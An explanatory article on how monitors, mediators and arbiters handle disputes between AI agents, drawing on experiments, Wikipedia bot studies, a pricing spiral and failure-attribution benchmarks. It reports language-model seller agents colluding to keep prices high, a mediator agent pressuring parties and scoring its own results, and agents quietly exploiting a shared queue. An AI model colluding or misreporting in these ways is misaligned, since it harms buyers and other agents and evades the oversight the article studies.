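# Arbitration and intervention in multi-agent AI systems: how monitor agents and human referees judge disputes between AI agents

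## What an arbiter does when AI agents conflict

In arbitration between AI agents, a third party with the power to decide settles their conflicts. Such conflicts arise in multi-agent systems, where several agents work in one environment and each agent's actions change what the others can do or get. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, describe these systems as moving quickly from laboratory prototypes into real use, where agents plan together, negotiate and divide up shared resources. Most of these agents are large language models, programs trained to produce text, connected to tools that let them act. Some of the vocabulary comes from research on governing software agents, which is older than language models.

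### The parties and the third parties

An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal with some independence, such as a program that books travel. Its *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for, such as the traveller. A *dispute* is a conflict that the parties have not settled themselves. The parties may be agents, or principals who disagree over what their agents did. For example, two booking agents that bid for the last seat on a flight are in conflict. If both accept the airline's decision, the conflict is settled. It becomes a dispute if the losing agent claims that it had already reserved the seat and the winner will not give way.

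Third parties differ in how much power they hold. A *monitor* watches the agents and can report but not rule, such as a program that reads a trading system's log and flags odd orders. A *mediator* proposes settlements that the parties can refuse, as when a scheduling program suggests that two delivery robots take turns at a lift. An *arbiter* can rule, and may be code, a model, a person or a panel. *S5-SHB Agent* (2026), a design for a smart home, includes an arbiter that acts when agents send different commands to the same device. A command from the safety agent always overrides the others. In other conflicts, a language model chooses based on the context, and if that fails, the system uses scores for past performance. A *referee* is a human arbiter who rules while the agents are still acting, like an official who sends a robot off during a robot football match.

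One program can hold several of these powers. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes older multi-agent systems in which "guardian" agents watched the others and could also fine or exclude them, so they were both monitors and arbiters. The roles are still worth separating, because an arbiter's mistake takes something away from someone, which is more serious than a monitor's false alarm.

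### Four kinds of dispute

*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) compares negotiation, mediation and set procedures on a power-grid problem. It traces conflicts between agents to a few recurring causes: misaligned goals, competition for resources, partial information, split authority and bad timing. An arbiter, however, is asked to decide a claim, so it helps to sort disputes by the type of claim.

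Two agents often want the same resource. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (2026) points out that when agents ask for the same cell in a simulated space, each request may be valid by itself, but the system cannot grant both. A shared environment has some rule for settling such conflicts, even if its designer never thought about one. If the system grants requests in the order they arrive, that order can change who gets access even when the agents' intentions stay the same. If it refuses every conflicting request, the order no longer matters, but useful activity may stop too.

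Huang and colleagues built a harder case, in which three agents, A, B and C, queued in that order for one graphics processor. Each had a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. The three jobs needed 30 hours in total, but the processor was cheap for only the first 20 and cost five times as much afterwards. An agent that had just finished a stage could move one other agent to the head of the queue. In four of six trials, A used this power after its first stage, and it always moved C. When the move was free, A and C tended to alternate, which used up exactly the 20 cheap hours (6 + 6 + 4 + 4). B was left with $180, and its first stage now cost $900. No agent had broken a rule, so an arbiter who wanted to help B would have to override a queue that had worked as designed.

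Agents may also give contradictory answers to the same task. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, analyst agents read complaints about an overheating phone and proposed slowing its processor, while engineer agents found a software fault and proposed a patch. A moderator agent, which tended to drift towards the larger group, had to choose between them. Dividing the prize between the two sides would not resolve this kind of dispute, because the agents disagree about what is wrong with the phone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to prevent conflicts between overlapping roles with explicit rules on which role has priority for each type of task, or to add an agent whose only job is to arbitrate. It warns that conflicts left implicit lead to contradictory outputs or endless loops.

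A dispute over delivery begins when one party says that the other did not do what they had agreed. Blame can be hard to assign, as an advertising experiment by Huang and colleagues shows, although no agent in it complained. One agent turned a phone's technical data into a report, another wrote advertising copy from the report, and a third polished the copy without access to the data. The data described the phone's tenfold digital zoom as lossy, but the finished advertisement promised zoom "without losing quality". The copywriting agent introduced the false claim, and the polishing agent let it through. A client who refused to pay would have to say which agent had failed and against what standard. To settle such questions, the parties can agree in advance on *acceptance criteria*, which are tests of whether the work satisfies the request.

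Finally, an agent may break a rule and harm others who may not be part of the conversation. Huang and colleagues had three seller agents set prices over ten rounds for identical goods that cost 10 each to supply. The prompts did not mention collusion, but prices climbed or stayed high in four of 15 runs, and in one of these the sellers exchanged messages about steady profits and avoiding price wars. In a market with a rule against collusion, the buyers would be the injured party, but they could not complain about messages they never saw. Such a case reaches an arbiter only if a monitor or another outsider brings it.

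### Preventing an act and punishing it afterwards

Some of these cases never need to reach a judge. Researchers who study normative multi-agent systems, in which explicit rules ("norms") govern what agents may do, have long distinguished two ways to uphold a rule. *Regimentation* makes the forbidden act impossible. *Enforcement* leaves the act possible, then detects and penalises it. *Governing Governance* (2017) illustrates enforcement with a passenger who boards a train without a ticket and owes a fine; if the passenger refuses to pay, another rule requires the guard to throw them off. Regimentation would instead use a locked ticket barrier to stop the passenger from boarding.

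Regimentation is convenient because it requires no detection and no ruling. The safety override in the smart home works this way, since the architecture guarantees that the safety agent's command prevails. However, *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes regimentation as reducing agents' autonomy by closing off some of the paths that a system could take, whereas sanctions only discourage. Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues, in *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, made the same complaint about the rule-governed systems of their day, most of which relied on constraints. Regimenting every action is also often difficult or impossible, according to *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015). Finally, a hard constraint allows no exceptions. *Governing Governance* gives the example of an agent that has to drive above the speed limit in an emergency.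 A speed limiter would prevent this, whereas a judge could excuse the driver afterwards.

Enforcement is weakest between the report and the penalty, where an arbiter's job is to check the report. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) starts with a simple mechanism in which agents report one another, the system removes every agent that a peer reports, and a removed agent earns nothing from then on. Because one agent's gain is another's loss in this setting, an agent could profit from a false report, and the mechanism has no one to check it. This is presumably why the paper goes on to more robust versions.

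Writing a rule into the prompts of language-model agents, instead of enforcing it, may not be enough to prevent conflict. Huang and colleagues tested this with five agents that shared a server with a capacity of 20 units of computing power. Each could request between 2 and 8 units. If the total of the requests, X, went over 20, each agent received its own request multiplied by (20/X)². Each agent would therefore have received 4 units if all five had requested 4, but only 2 if all five had requested 8. The server reported the damage to the agents each round. Prompts that ranked avoiding overload above an agent's own results made the system more efficient, but they did not end the overload. The reduction was a crude penalty, because it also cut the share of an agent that had asked for little. A cap of 4 units per agent would have prevented the overload, but it would have wasted capacity whenever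 some agents needed less than their share and others could have used more.

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) treats the choice between the two methods as a decision about architecture. Conventional building-code software checks a design once, before construction, while agents that make decisions every day need somebody or something to check their behaviour continuously. The rules themselves may also turn out to be wrong. *Institutional AI* (2026), which reports an experiment on suppressing collusion between language-model firms, lists "meta-governance", the revision of norms after the system has failed under them, alongside regimentation and enforcement.

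### A negotiation with and without a mediator

Neither method helps much when agents have broken no rule but still cannot agree. Huang and colleagues tested this situation, which they called "non-convergence without an arbitrator". Three agents with conflicting instructions had to produce one plan for a cultural festival. Agent A represented an East Asian community and called for a large midday performance and a formal banquet at round tables. Agent B represented a South Asian religious community and required absolute silence at midday and no shoes in sacred areas. Agent C represented a modern Western community, insisted on shoes for safety, and preferred a buffet.

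In each round, the three agents received the current draft and replied in parallel. A fourth, the Summary Agent, then reported their positions and conflicts and scored their progress toward agreement from 0 to 10. A score of 3 or less meant deadlock over incompatible demands, and a score above 8 meant unanimous agreement on a plan that satisfied every constraint. A run counted as converged if its score reached 8 in any of its ten rounds.

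The two conditions differed only in the Summary Agent's prompt. In the control condition, the agent described the conflicts and proposed nothing. In the other, it also offered compromises, such as a new time for the performance or special flooring that would make the sacred areas as safe without shoes as with them. Each condition had three runs. With mediation, scores in all three runs rose sharply by the second or third round, passed 8 and settled between 9 and 10 out of 10. Without it, two runs stayed near 5 throughout, and one rose above 8 only sporadically, between rounds seven and ten. An appendix describes unmediated talks whose score stayed at 2 to 3, which does not fit well with the scores near 5 in the main text.

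The excerpts in that appendix suggest how the talks stalled. B wanted silence from 12:00 to 12:30. A repeatedly offered to shorten its performance, from 30 minutes to 15 and then to 10, but it kept the noon start, so each offer still conflicted with B's request. By round three of the mediated talks, A had offered to move the performance to one o'clock. B kept its half hour, and by round six the score was 9. The mediator probably helped by steering the agents towards a concession that could work, since A had been willing to concede something all along.

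Despite the experiment's name, the Summary Agent was a mediator and could not impose anything in either condition. The result is therefore evidence for having someone propose settlements, but it doesn't show what an arbiter with the power to order them would add. The evidence is also not strong. By the paper's own pass mark, two of the three unmediated runs failed and none of the mediated ones did. If two of the six runs were going to fail whatever the prompt, there was a one in five chance that both would be in the unmediated group. The high, steady scores under mediation are more persuasive than that count, but the Summary Agent awarded them itself, so it was grading its own work. In its reports in the mediated runs, the agent not only proposed compromises but also gave each community a rising or falling reputation score and warned of bad press if the talks stalled. This pressure may account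 for part of the change.

The festival dispute also had a solution, so this one scenario cannot show what mediation would achieve when no arrangement suits everyone. In the processor queue, for example, 30 hours of work would not fit into 20 cheap hours, so at least one agent had to lose out and could reject a mediator's proposal. The scores are also weak evidence of fairness, because they measured agreement, and A secured much of that agreement by giving up the midday slot it had asked for.

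### The order of decisions

The designer of an arbiter must first decide which acts to make impossible, because the arbiter will never have to judge those. Each later decision depends on the one before it. Suppose that B complains about the processor queue. The designer needs a test for whether this is a dispute or only disappointment with a rule that B accepted. The designer then needs to work out what evidence is available. The queue's log would show who promoted whom, but the reasons, if they matter, are in the agents' own messages. The designer can set a *threshold*, the level of evidence or expected harm at which the arbiter steps in, only after establishing what the arbiter will be able to see.

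The threshold affects who should judge, since code can act between two stages of a job, while a person may need until the next day. The judge needs a range of *interventions*, from issuing a notice to removing an agent, and a rule for *escalation*, which means passing a case to a higher or human arbiter. The designer also has to decide how much *discretion* to give the arbiter over whatever these rules leave open. An arbiter that deals with A, B and C every day may come to favour one of them. Safeguards against this bias depend on who judges and with how much discretion, so they come late in the design, but they have to be in place before the first ruling for anyone to notice bias from the start.

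## Telling a dispute from ordinary disagreement

Agents that work together constantly contradict one another, but few of these contradictions need a judge. One agent rejects another's draft or corrects its file, and the work continues. An arbiter would slow the whole system down if it stepped in every time, but if it waited for an obvious crisis, it would miss cases like the processor queue, where A and C used up the cheap hours without breaking a rule. How cases reach an arbiter partly determines which of these mistakes it makes.

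### How a case reaches the arbiter

A case can arrive in three ways: an agent complains, a monitor detects a suspicious pattern, or a deadline passes without agreement.

In *AGENTREL04-BP01 Implement the arbiter agent pattern for coordinated multi-agent systems*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends that agents do their routine work without supervision and that an arbiter step in only when one of them explicitly asks for a ruling. AWS warns developers not to send every interaction through the arbiter, because it would become a bottleneck. If agents want the same resource, the arbiter follows an order of priority. If they have reached conflicting decisions, it compares their confidence scores, and if an action has broken a constraint, it gives instructions for undoing the action. Cases it cannot resolve go to a human. In *Multi Agent Collaboration with Strands*, AWS uses "Arbiter pattern"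 for a different design, in which a supervisor assigns tasks to agents and has new ones created when none is suitable.

AWS has a good reason to want a single place for rulings. In the least mature systems described in its *Multi-agent orchestration*, agents sort out conflicts directly, get stuck or leave inconsistent data behind, and developers find out only after an incident. But an agent will complain only if it has lost something, knows it and can reach the arbiter. Agents that gain from an arrangement at others' expense will not complain. A and C had no reason to report the processor queue, and neither did the sellers who kept prices high have reason to report one another. AWS advises developers to track how often conflicts occur and which pairs of agents have the most. If those figures come from requests for arbitration, two agents that quietly exploit a third will appear to coordinate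 well.

A monitor can fill this gap because it does not need anyone to complain. It might look for statistical signs of collusion in prices. It also has to sort what it finds. *ArgRE* (2026), a system in which agents negotiate the requirements for a piece of software, first flags pairs of requirements that may clash. A language model then labels each pair as redundant, a conflict over resources or a logical incompatibility. Redundant pairs may be merged, and only the conflicts go to debate. In a self-driving car example, a safety agent's proposal of 500 milliseconds and an efficiency agent's limit of 30 milliseconds counted as a conflict over resources.

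Some disagreements should be allowed to persist. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) argues that when a task involves values, as content moderation does, disagreement may be a stable feature of the case rather than a defect that more discussion would fix. The paper proposes a layer that examines the agents' reasoning as well as their decisions, then decides the case, inquires further or escalates.

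Deadlines catch standoffs in which no agent complains and no single action looks wrong. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on the dining philosophers problem, in which five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. A run counted as deadlocked if every agent held exactly one fork at the end of any step, or if 30 steps passed before every agent had eaten enough.

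When the agents acted simultaneously, deadlock rates ranged from 25% of runs for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Taking turns eliminated deadlock for three of the five models, but Claude Opus 4.5 still deadlocked in 60% of its 20 runs. Its agents chose to wait so often that they ran out of time. A monitor that checked only whether every fork was taken would have missed those deadlocks.

An arbiter that steps in at a deadline can't tell from the deadline alone whether agents are stuck or just slow, so the timing matters. In the simultaneous version, Gemini's deadlock rate was 87% with one round of messages before each action, but zero in 20 runs with three rounds. An arbiter that stepped in after one round would have taken on many cases the agents could have settled with two more rounds.

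### What the Wikipedia bots were doing

A monitor also needs a way to recognize conflict. Two studies of Wikipedia's bots, programs that make routine edits to the encyclopedia, reached very different conclusions about what conflict looks like. Both examined reverts, edits that undo someone else's edit by restoring an earlier version of the page.

*Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes et al., 2016) used reverts to measure disagreement in 13 language editions over Wikipedia's first ten years. On the English edition, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human reverted other humans 3 times. Bots averaged 185 such reverts on the Portuguese edition and 24 on the German one. The researchers also plotted each pair of bots' reverts over time as a line that rose by one when the first bot reverted the second and fell by one when the second reverted the first.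 A jagged line near zero meant that the reverts were going back and forth. Among pairs of English bots with at least one revert between them, 46% had reverted each other, compared with 9% of human pairs. The researchers acknowledged that bots make far more edits than humans and that reverts were a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans'. They still concluded that well-meaning bots could carry on "sterile 'fights'" for years.

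Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, disagreed. They collected 924,945 reverts between bots on seven language editions up to the end of 2016, of which 561,936 were on encyclopedia articles. In 93.9% of cases, the reverted bot had not responded on the same article. The median time between an edit and its revert was 62 days, longer than would be expected in a fight. The studies differ partly because Tsvetkova and colleagues measured reciprocity across a pair's whole history rather than article by article. Two bots therefore counted as reverting each other even if each had undone the other only once, on different articles and years apart.

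Geiger and Halfaker also reconstructed what the bots had been doing. Xqbot and DarknessBot, for example, both repaired redirects, the pages that forward readers from one title to another. In February 2009, a human editor renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States by adding spaces around the dash, and Xqbot updated an old redirect to match. Later that year, another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the redirect back. In the data, this appears as DarknessBot reverting Xqbot, but both bots were running the same code, and the disagreement was between the human editors over how to format the title.

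To find out how common genuine conflict was, Geiger and Halfaker sorted reverts by the short summaries bots leave with their edits, using more than 60 text patterns, and checked random samples by hand. Of the reverts on articles, 95.8% repaired redirects or maintained links between language editions. Their most cautious estimate put genuine conflict at no more than 4%, and further assumptions lowered it to about 0.5%.

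Both figures depend on the summaries, which describe what a developer meant a bot to do. When CyberBot II malfunctioned, it deleted references under summaries that described "rescuing" them. The lower figure also leaves out slow and one-off reverts, some of which may have been real conflicts. Both researchers had worked for the foundation that runs Wikipedia, so they knew the bots well but were not outsiders. Even so, the 4% ceiling is low enough to reject the idea that most reverts were conflicts.

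A stricter count of reverts would not have separated disputes from routine work. Geiger and Halfaker picked out the reverts that came within 180 days and belonged to a repeated exchange between the same two bots on the same page. Of the 30,642 they listed, they had classified all but 3,007 as routine work. A monitor that raised an alarm at every quick, repeated reversal would therefore have been wrong about nine times out of ten. Some of the routine exchanges even looked like long wars. For example, one bot added a notice when an administrator locked a page and another removed it when the lock expired, so the notice was added and removed many times on pages that administrators locked often.

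It is more useful to test for conflict by asking whether the agents would keep undoing each other's work if nothing else changed. A count of contradictory actions does not measure this. If Xqbot had run again on the page that DarknessBot had just edited, it would have left the redirect alone, because the redirect now pointed to the article's current title. Mathbot and FrescoBot, however, kept undoing each other's work. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematical topics and wrote links in a long form. FrescoBot shortened the links every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. They made 41 reverts between April 2010 and October 2012 before anyone noticed.

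Agents can get into a loop like this even when their principals agree. CyberBot II was meant to add archived copies to references with dead links, but a bug made it remove part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT, whose job was to repair broken references, put the missing part back. The two bots reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages, including 41 times on one page in four days. Their developers agreed about what should happen, and CyberBot II's developer fixed the bug after hearing about it.

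A different conflict involving Mathbot was a real dispute. Mathbot added links that Wikipedia's guidelines discouraged, and its developer defended them as useful to mathematicians. Editors argued for two months and wrote 17,500 words before they agreed to keep separate lists. Both conflicts appeared in the data as reverts, but only this one needed someone to decide between two positions.

### A price spiral that nobody reported

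Programs can also get into serious trouble without undoing anything. In 2011, two Amazon sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were each offering a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper new copy cost $1,730,045.91. The biologist Michael Eisen tracked the listings daily and explained the cause in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, slightly undercutting it. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Fortune (2020) reported that both sellers were apparently using automated pricing.

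Each full cycle multiplied both prices by the product of these two numbers:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

The prices therefore rose by about 26.84% a day, doubling in just under three days. Soon after Eisen began watching, bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57. Eight more daily cycles multiplied that by about 6.70, to the peak of $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day, profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook soon followed with $134.97, again about 1.27 times profnath's price.

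Each rule made some sense by itself. Profnath presumably wanted to have the cheapest new copy. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if someone placed an order, so it needed a margin. The combination was dangerous because prices rise until someone intervenes if the product of the two multipliers is above 1. If bordeebook had asked for only 0.1% more than profnath, the product would have been about 0.9993, and because that is below 1, both prices would have slowly fallen.

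Neither program had grounds for reporting a problem, and neither seller seems to have been watching. A monitor that counted reversals would have found none, because both programs kept pushing the price to new levels. A crude limit would have worked much better. An alarm set to go off when a new copy cost 1,000 times as much as the cheapest used one, or about $35,500, would have sounded about 27 days before the peak, assuming the price grew at the same rate throughout.

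### Conflicts created by timing

Agents whose rules are compatible can still conflict because of when they act. *Position* (2026), a paper on coordinating agents that share data, describes two coding agents working on one project. Agent A reads a file of shared functions and starts writing a program that uses them. Before A finishes, agent B rewrites the file. A's finished program then relies on functions that may no longer exist in that form. Programmers call this a *stale read*. Language-model agents are especially prone to it because they can spend a long time between reading and writing.

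*CoAgent* (2026) gives an example in which two agents each reasoned without error, but their interleaved reads and writes left the system in a state they could not have produced by working one after the other. An arbiter can check whether a disputed outcome would have been possible with either agent going first. If not, timing caused the damage, and there may be no agent to blame.

Counting clashes can miss such cases as well as exaggerate them. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu and Karthik (2026) tried to combine 747 pairs of code changes that AI agents had proposed for the same project at around the same time. Nearly 42% of the conflicts they found were structural, as when one agent had deleted a file that the other had modified. They treat their counts as a lower bound because they looked only for clashes in the text. In the stale-read example, A and B changed different files,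 so comparing the text would not have revealed the problem.

Timing can also decide who wins when agents make valid requests for the same grid cell. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* tested five ways of settling these contests on a grid where each cell could hold only one agent. One method refused every agent that wanted a contested cell, and another processed requests one at a time in order of arrival. The other three handled all the requests together and picked a winner by fixed identity number, by random ticket, or by a priority that rotated each turn.

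The researchers set up eight situations with six agents each and ran the five methods on all 720 possible orders of arrival, for a total of 28,800 trials. When the system processed requests one at a time, changing only the order of arrival produced four different final arrangements in the situation where agents competed for a cell, and six in a situation where no two agents wanted the same cell. In the second situation, the agents stood in a line and each wanted to step into the cell that the agent in front was leaving. An agent whose request arrived too early found the cell still occupied and stayed put. The other four methods gave the same arrangement whatever the order, as long as the tickets and priorities stayed fixed.

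But removing the effect of order did not make a method good. In longer tests of 24 turns, either six agents had to pass through a doorway or four agents had to visit a shared hub and return home. The last column of the table gives the share of agents in the doorway test that failed at least eight times in a row to move.

| Method | Reached goal, doorway | Reached goal, hub | Long waits, doorway |
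|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all contenders | 31.25% | 0% | 68.75% |
| Order of arrival | 89.58% | 100% | 4.17% |
| Fixed identity number | 91.67% | 100% | 7.64% |
| Random ticket | 90.28% | 100% | 6.94% |
| Rotating priority | 88.89% | 100% | 8.33% |

Refusing everyone probably failed because the same agents asked for the same cell on the next turn and the system refused them again. The differences between the other methods in the doorway test are small. Ranking agents by fixed numbers did well on progress, but it can favour the same agent every time. Hasan and BusiReddyGari's experiment also let the lower-numbered agent win whenever two reached for the same fork.

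All of these results come from agents following a simple script. When the researchers examined 30 earlier runs with language models, they found 5,379 proposed actions in the part they could reconstruct, but only 150 moves and no valid contest over a cell. The tests therefore show what each method does when agents collide, but not how often language-model agents will collide.

An arbiter could use the same procedure on a real complaint. With six requests in the log, it could replay them in all 720 possible orders and count how often the losing agent would have won. If that agent would have won half the time, it lost because of when its request arrived. It may still have no claim if all the agents had accepted a first-come, first-served rule.

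## What the arbiter needs to know

Replaying agents' requests works only if someone logged them all, and the arbiter also has to know which rule the agents had accepted. Most disputes require several pieces of evidence like these. Different parties hold this evidence, and some of them stand to gain from the ruling.

### The evidence, in order of need

If a traveller's agent books two nights through a hotel's agent and the traveller then refuses to pay, the arbiter should begin with each agent's instructions and permissions, because they help determine whether anyone did anything wrong. If the traveller set a limit of $400 and the agent spent $500, the agent exceeded its authority. If there was no limit, the traveller may just regret the purchase. The principals hold this evidence in the prompts and settings they gave their agents, and they can rewrite a prompt after a dispute begins. The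 evidence is often missing from logs, many of which record only what the agents produced. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 184 such logs of failed runs and concluded that in at least 21% of cases, developers could not reliably work out who was at fault.

The arbiter needs to know what the two sides agreed, such as the price and the deadline for cancelling. Sellers often publish their terms on their own websites, where they can change them after the sale. Agents that bargain in ordinary language may also understand the deal differently, in which case the arbiter has no settled terms and must interpret their messages.

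Establishing what each agent did, and when, helps only after that. The agents' developers or the platform usually keep logs of these actions. An agent's message that it has booked a room is weak evidence because the agent may be mistaken. The hotel's reservation record is better evidence. Chen and colleagues collected new logs with a program placed between the agents and the language model that captured every request and reply, so the record did not depend on the agents' accounts. Even a complete log can be misleading if two machines' clocks are out of sync and the dispute is about which request came first.

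The arbiter also needs to know the state of the shared environment when the agents acted. Querying the hotel's booking system the next day returns that day's availability, which may differ from what it was when the agent asked for a room. Without a snapshot or a full history of changes, the arbiter may judge an agent careless for acting on outdated information that was correct when the agent read it.

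Finally, the arbiter needs an estimate of the harm that will follow if it does nothing. The complaining party often knows most about this harm but has a reason to exaggerate it. The arbiter cannot verify the estimate from logs because it is a forecast, and the harm may fall on outsiders whom neither agent mentions. The estimate comes last because a large loss does not entitle a party to a remedy if everyone kept to the agreement. When damage is spreading quickly, however, an arbiter may have to act on the estimate before the rest of the evidence arrives.

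### Proof of action and proof of satisfaction

A log can prove that an agent did everything it claims without showing that it did what the principal wanted. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel-planning run in which one agent recorded nightly hotel prices as if they covered two nights. The error remained through later planning and checking. A correction to the food and activities budget fixed a separate mistake but left the lodging total unchanged.

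Suppose the traveller had allowed $200 for two nights' lodging and the agent chose a room that cost $150 a night. The log would show a genuine search, choice and check, but the bill would be $300. Signing the log entries would not help, because nobody doubts that the agent took those steps. To decide whether the agent satisfied the request, the arbiter needs the outcome (the hotel's bill) and acceptance criteria to compare it with, such as "no more than $200 for both nights". Criteria also have gaps. If the traveller needed a room near a conference but the criteria covered only the price, a cheap room an hour away would pass.

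Even when a result clearly fails, an arbiter that automatically blamed the agent that delivered it would often blame the wrong one. *CoLFA* (2026) examined failures in which the decisive error was an agent's decision. In the multi-agent part of LongRCA Bench, an agent other than the one that produced the final output made that error in 65.3% of cases. The figure was 36.8% for cases from a hand-built system in Who&When, an older benchmark.

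### Assigning blame from logs

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether language models can identify the agent responsible for a failure. It contains logs of 184 failed attempts by 127 multi-agent systems to answer real-world questions. An algorithm assembled most of the systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. Magentic-One, a hand-designed system of five specialised agents, produced logs of up to 130 steps.

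Three experts labelled each failure with the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error. An error counted as decisive if correcting it, with all earlier steps unchanged and later steps adjusted to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualified, the experts chose the earliest. The work took about 84 hours in total. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels at first, and the three discussed those until they agreed.

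The researchers then had GPT-4o read the logs in three ways: all at once, one step at a time until it found a mistake, or by repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The figures below are averages over the two types of system, with and without access to the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
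| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The paper's headline accuracy figures, 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for finding the step, come from different methods. The method that was best at naming the agent did worse than chance at finding the step. An arbiter that relied on it would often punish the right agent for the wrong act, and the agent's principal would have strong grounds for appeal. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

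The methods did better across many cases taken together than on individual cases. For the hand-built system, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. That helps a developer decide which agent to repair, but it is much less useful to an arbiter, who has to decide whether the web-browsing agent was at fault in a particular case.

Scores on the same failures had risen a great deal by October 2026. In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) compared eight methods on 1,228 failed runs, using the same model, Jev, for each method. Jev chooses among fixed options and attaches a probability to each. It did not have the correct answers to the original tasks.

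Their own method, also called BLADE, focuses on the points where one agent uses another's work. In one run, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake went into the final answer. A method that only traced the information to its source would lead back to the program, which had been right.

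BLADE first identifies which earlier steps each step depended on, keeping at most two. It then checks whether the later agent used each source faithfully, introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. Finally, the model rereads the whole log with these findings and picks the decisive step, which may be one the checks did not flag. Tracing dependencies alone gave mixed results, but adding the checks raised accuracy in identifying the decisive step by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points in the four sets of failures where the researchers tested this. Running the model on all 1,228 logs cost an estimated $1.90, so price would not stop an arbiter from using BLADE.

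| Failures | Whole log at once: agent / step | BLADE: agent / step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, teams assembled by an algorithm | 64.3% / 50.0% | 66.7% / 54.0% |
| Who&When, hand-built system | 50.0% / 24.1% | 58.6% / 31.0% |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | 80.4% / 78.7% | 84.0% / 80.9% |
| Who&When Pro, DyLAN | 59.9% / 52.6% | 59.2% / 56.6% |
| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT | 46.9% / 54.3% | 65.4% / 65.4% |

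Most of the improvement since 2025 probably comes from the change of model. On the hand-built system, GPT-4o found the right step in 3.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once without the correct answer. Jev reached 24.1% with the same approach, and BLADE added only 6.9 points to that. Repeated halving, a 2025 method, had the same accuracy as BLADE on those failures once it used Jev.

The highest scores in the table come from Who&When Pro, a successor benchmark with 12,326 failed runs. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's creators took successful runs, inserted an error into each, and kept only the runs that then failed. So they knew exactly which agent and step were to blame. But an inserted error can leave traces that a real one would not.

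In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found such traces in two of the systems in Who&When Pro. A simple word-based classifier that examined each step's reasoning in isolation found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. In one of these systems, ALFAgent, the recorded reasoning stopped right after the inserted error, so a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, which was not trained on the benchmark, scored 58.8%.

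Models that Xu and Gao trained on ALFAgent's labels scored at least 99.7%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. The untrained models lost at most 9 points. An arbiter should therefore be wary of a blame-assigning model when the evidence for its accuracy comes from inserted errors. Guo and colleagues used other systems from the benchmark and removed records that revealed the inserted errors, including one in Magentic-One that exposed the altered step in 636 of 811 runs. This may make their scores more reliable, but Xu and Gao did not run their full tests on those systems.

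LongRCA Bench is closer to what an arbiter would face, because its 1,140 failures happened in ordinary use of the systems and its logs average 156 steps. Half of the decisive errors occurred at least 48 steps before the end. The best of six methods named the right agent in 51.1% of cases and the right step in 24.1%, but always blaming the role most often at fault in each type of task would already have named the right agent in 40.3%.

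People also found these logs hard to judge. When two annotators independently labelled the same run, they named the same agent 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the differences before the labels became final, but some of the models' apparent mistakes may still be defensible readings of an ambiguous log. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes this case with a benchmark that compares models' answers with several experts' views instead of one correct answer, and reports that models do well on it if they answer several times. An arbiter could also ask a model several times, to get a short list of possible causes with reasons that a person or another program can check.

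Part of the disagreement is about responsibility, which an arbiter cannot settle from logs. Suppose the polishing agent that let through the false claim about the phone's zoom had also been assigned to check the copy against the technical data. Zhang, Yin and colleagues would blame the copywriter, whose error came first. Chen and colleagues would blame the polishing agent, because they treat a mistake as recoverable as long as a later agent has an explicit duty to catch it. Both rules are reasonable, since the first encourages careful writing and the second careful review, but the parties need to know which one applies before the work begins.

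### Recording the terms in advance

Some facts are much easier to record during a transaction than to reconstruct afterwards. On June 24, 2026, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched the Legal Context Protocol with the technology company Integra Ledger and other partners, according to a press release that Cejvan (2026) republished as *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*. The companies behind the protocol told The Paypers that agreements between agents currently tend to lack verifiable terms, a defined jurisdiction and a clear path to recourse (*AAA and Integra Ledger launch agentic commerce legal protocol*).

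The American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* describes the protocol as a way to make legal terms "discoverable, verifiable, and connected to agentic transactions". A seller places a small file at a standard address on its website, and the file points to a document containing the terms. An agent can then find the terms before it buys anything, without searching the site.

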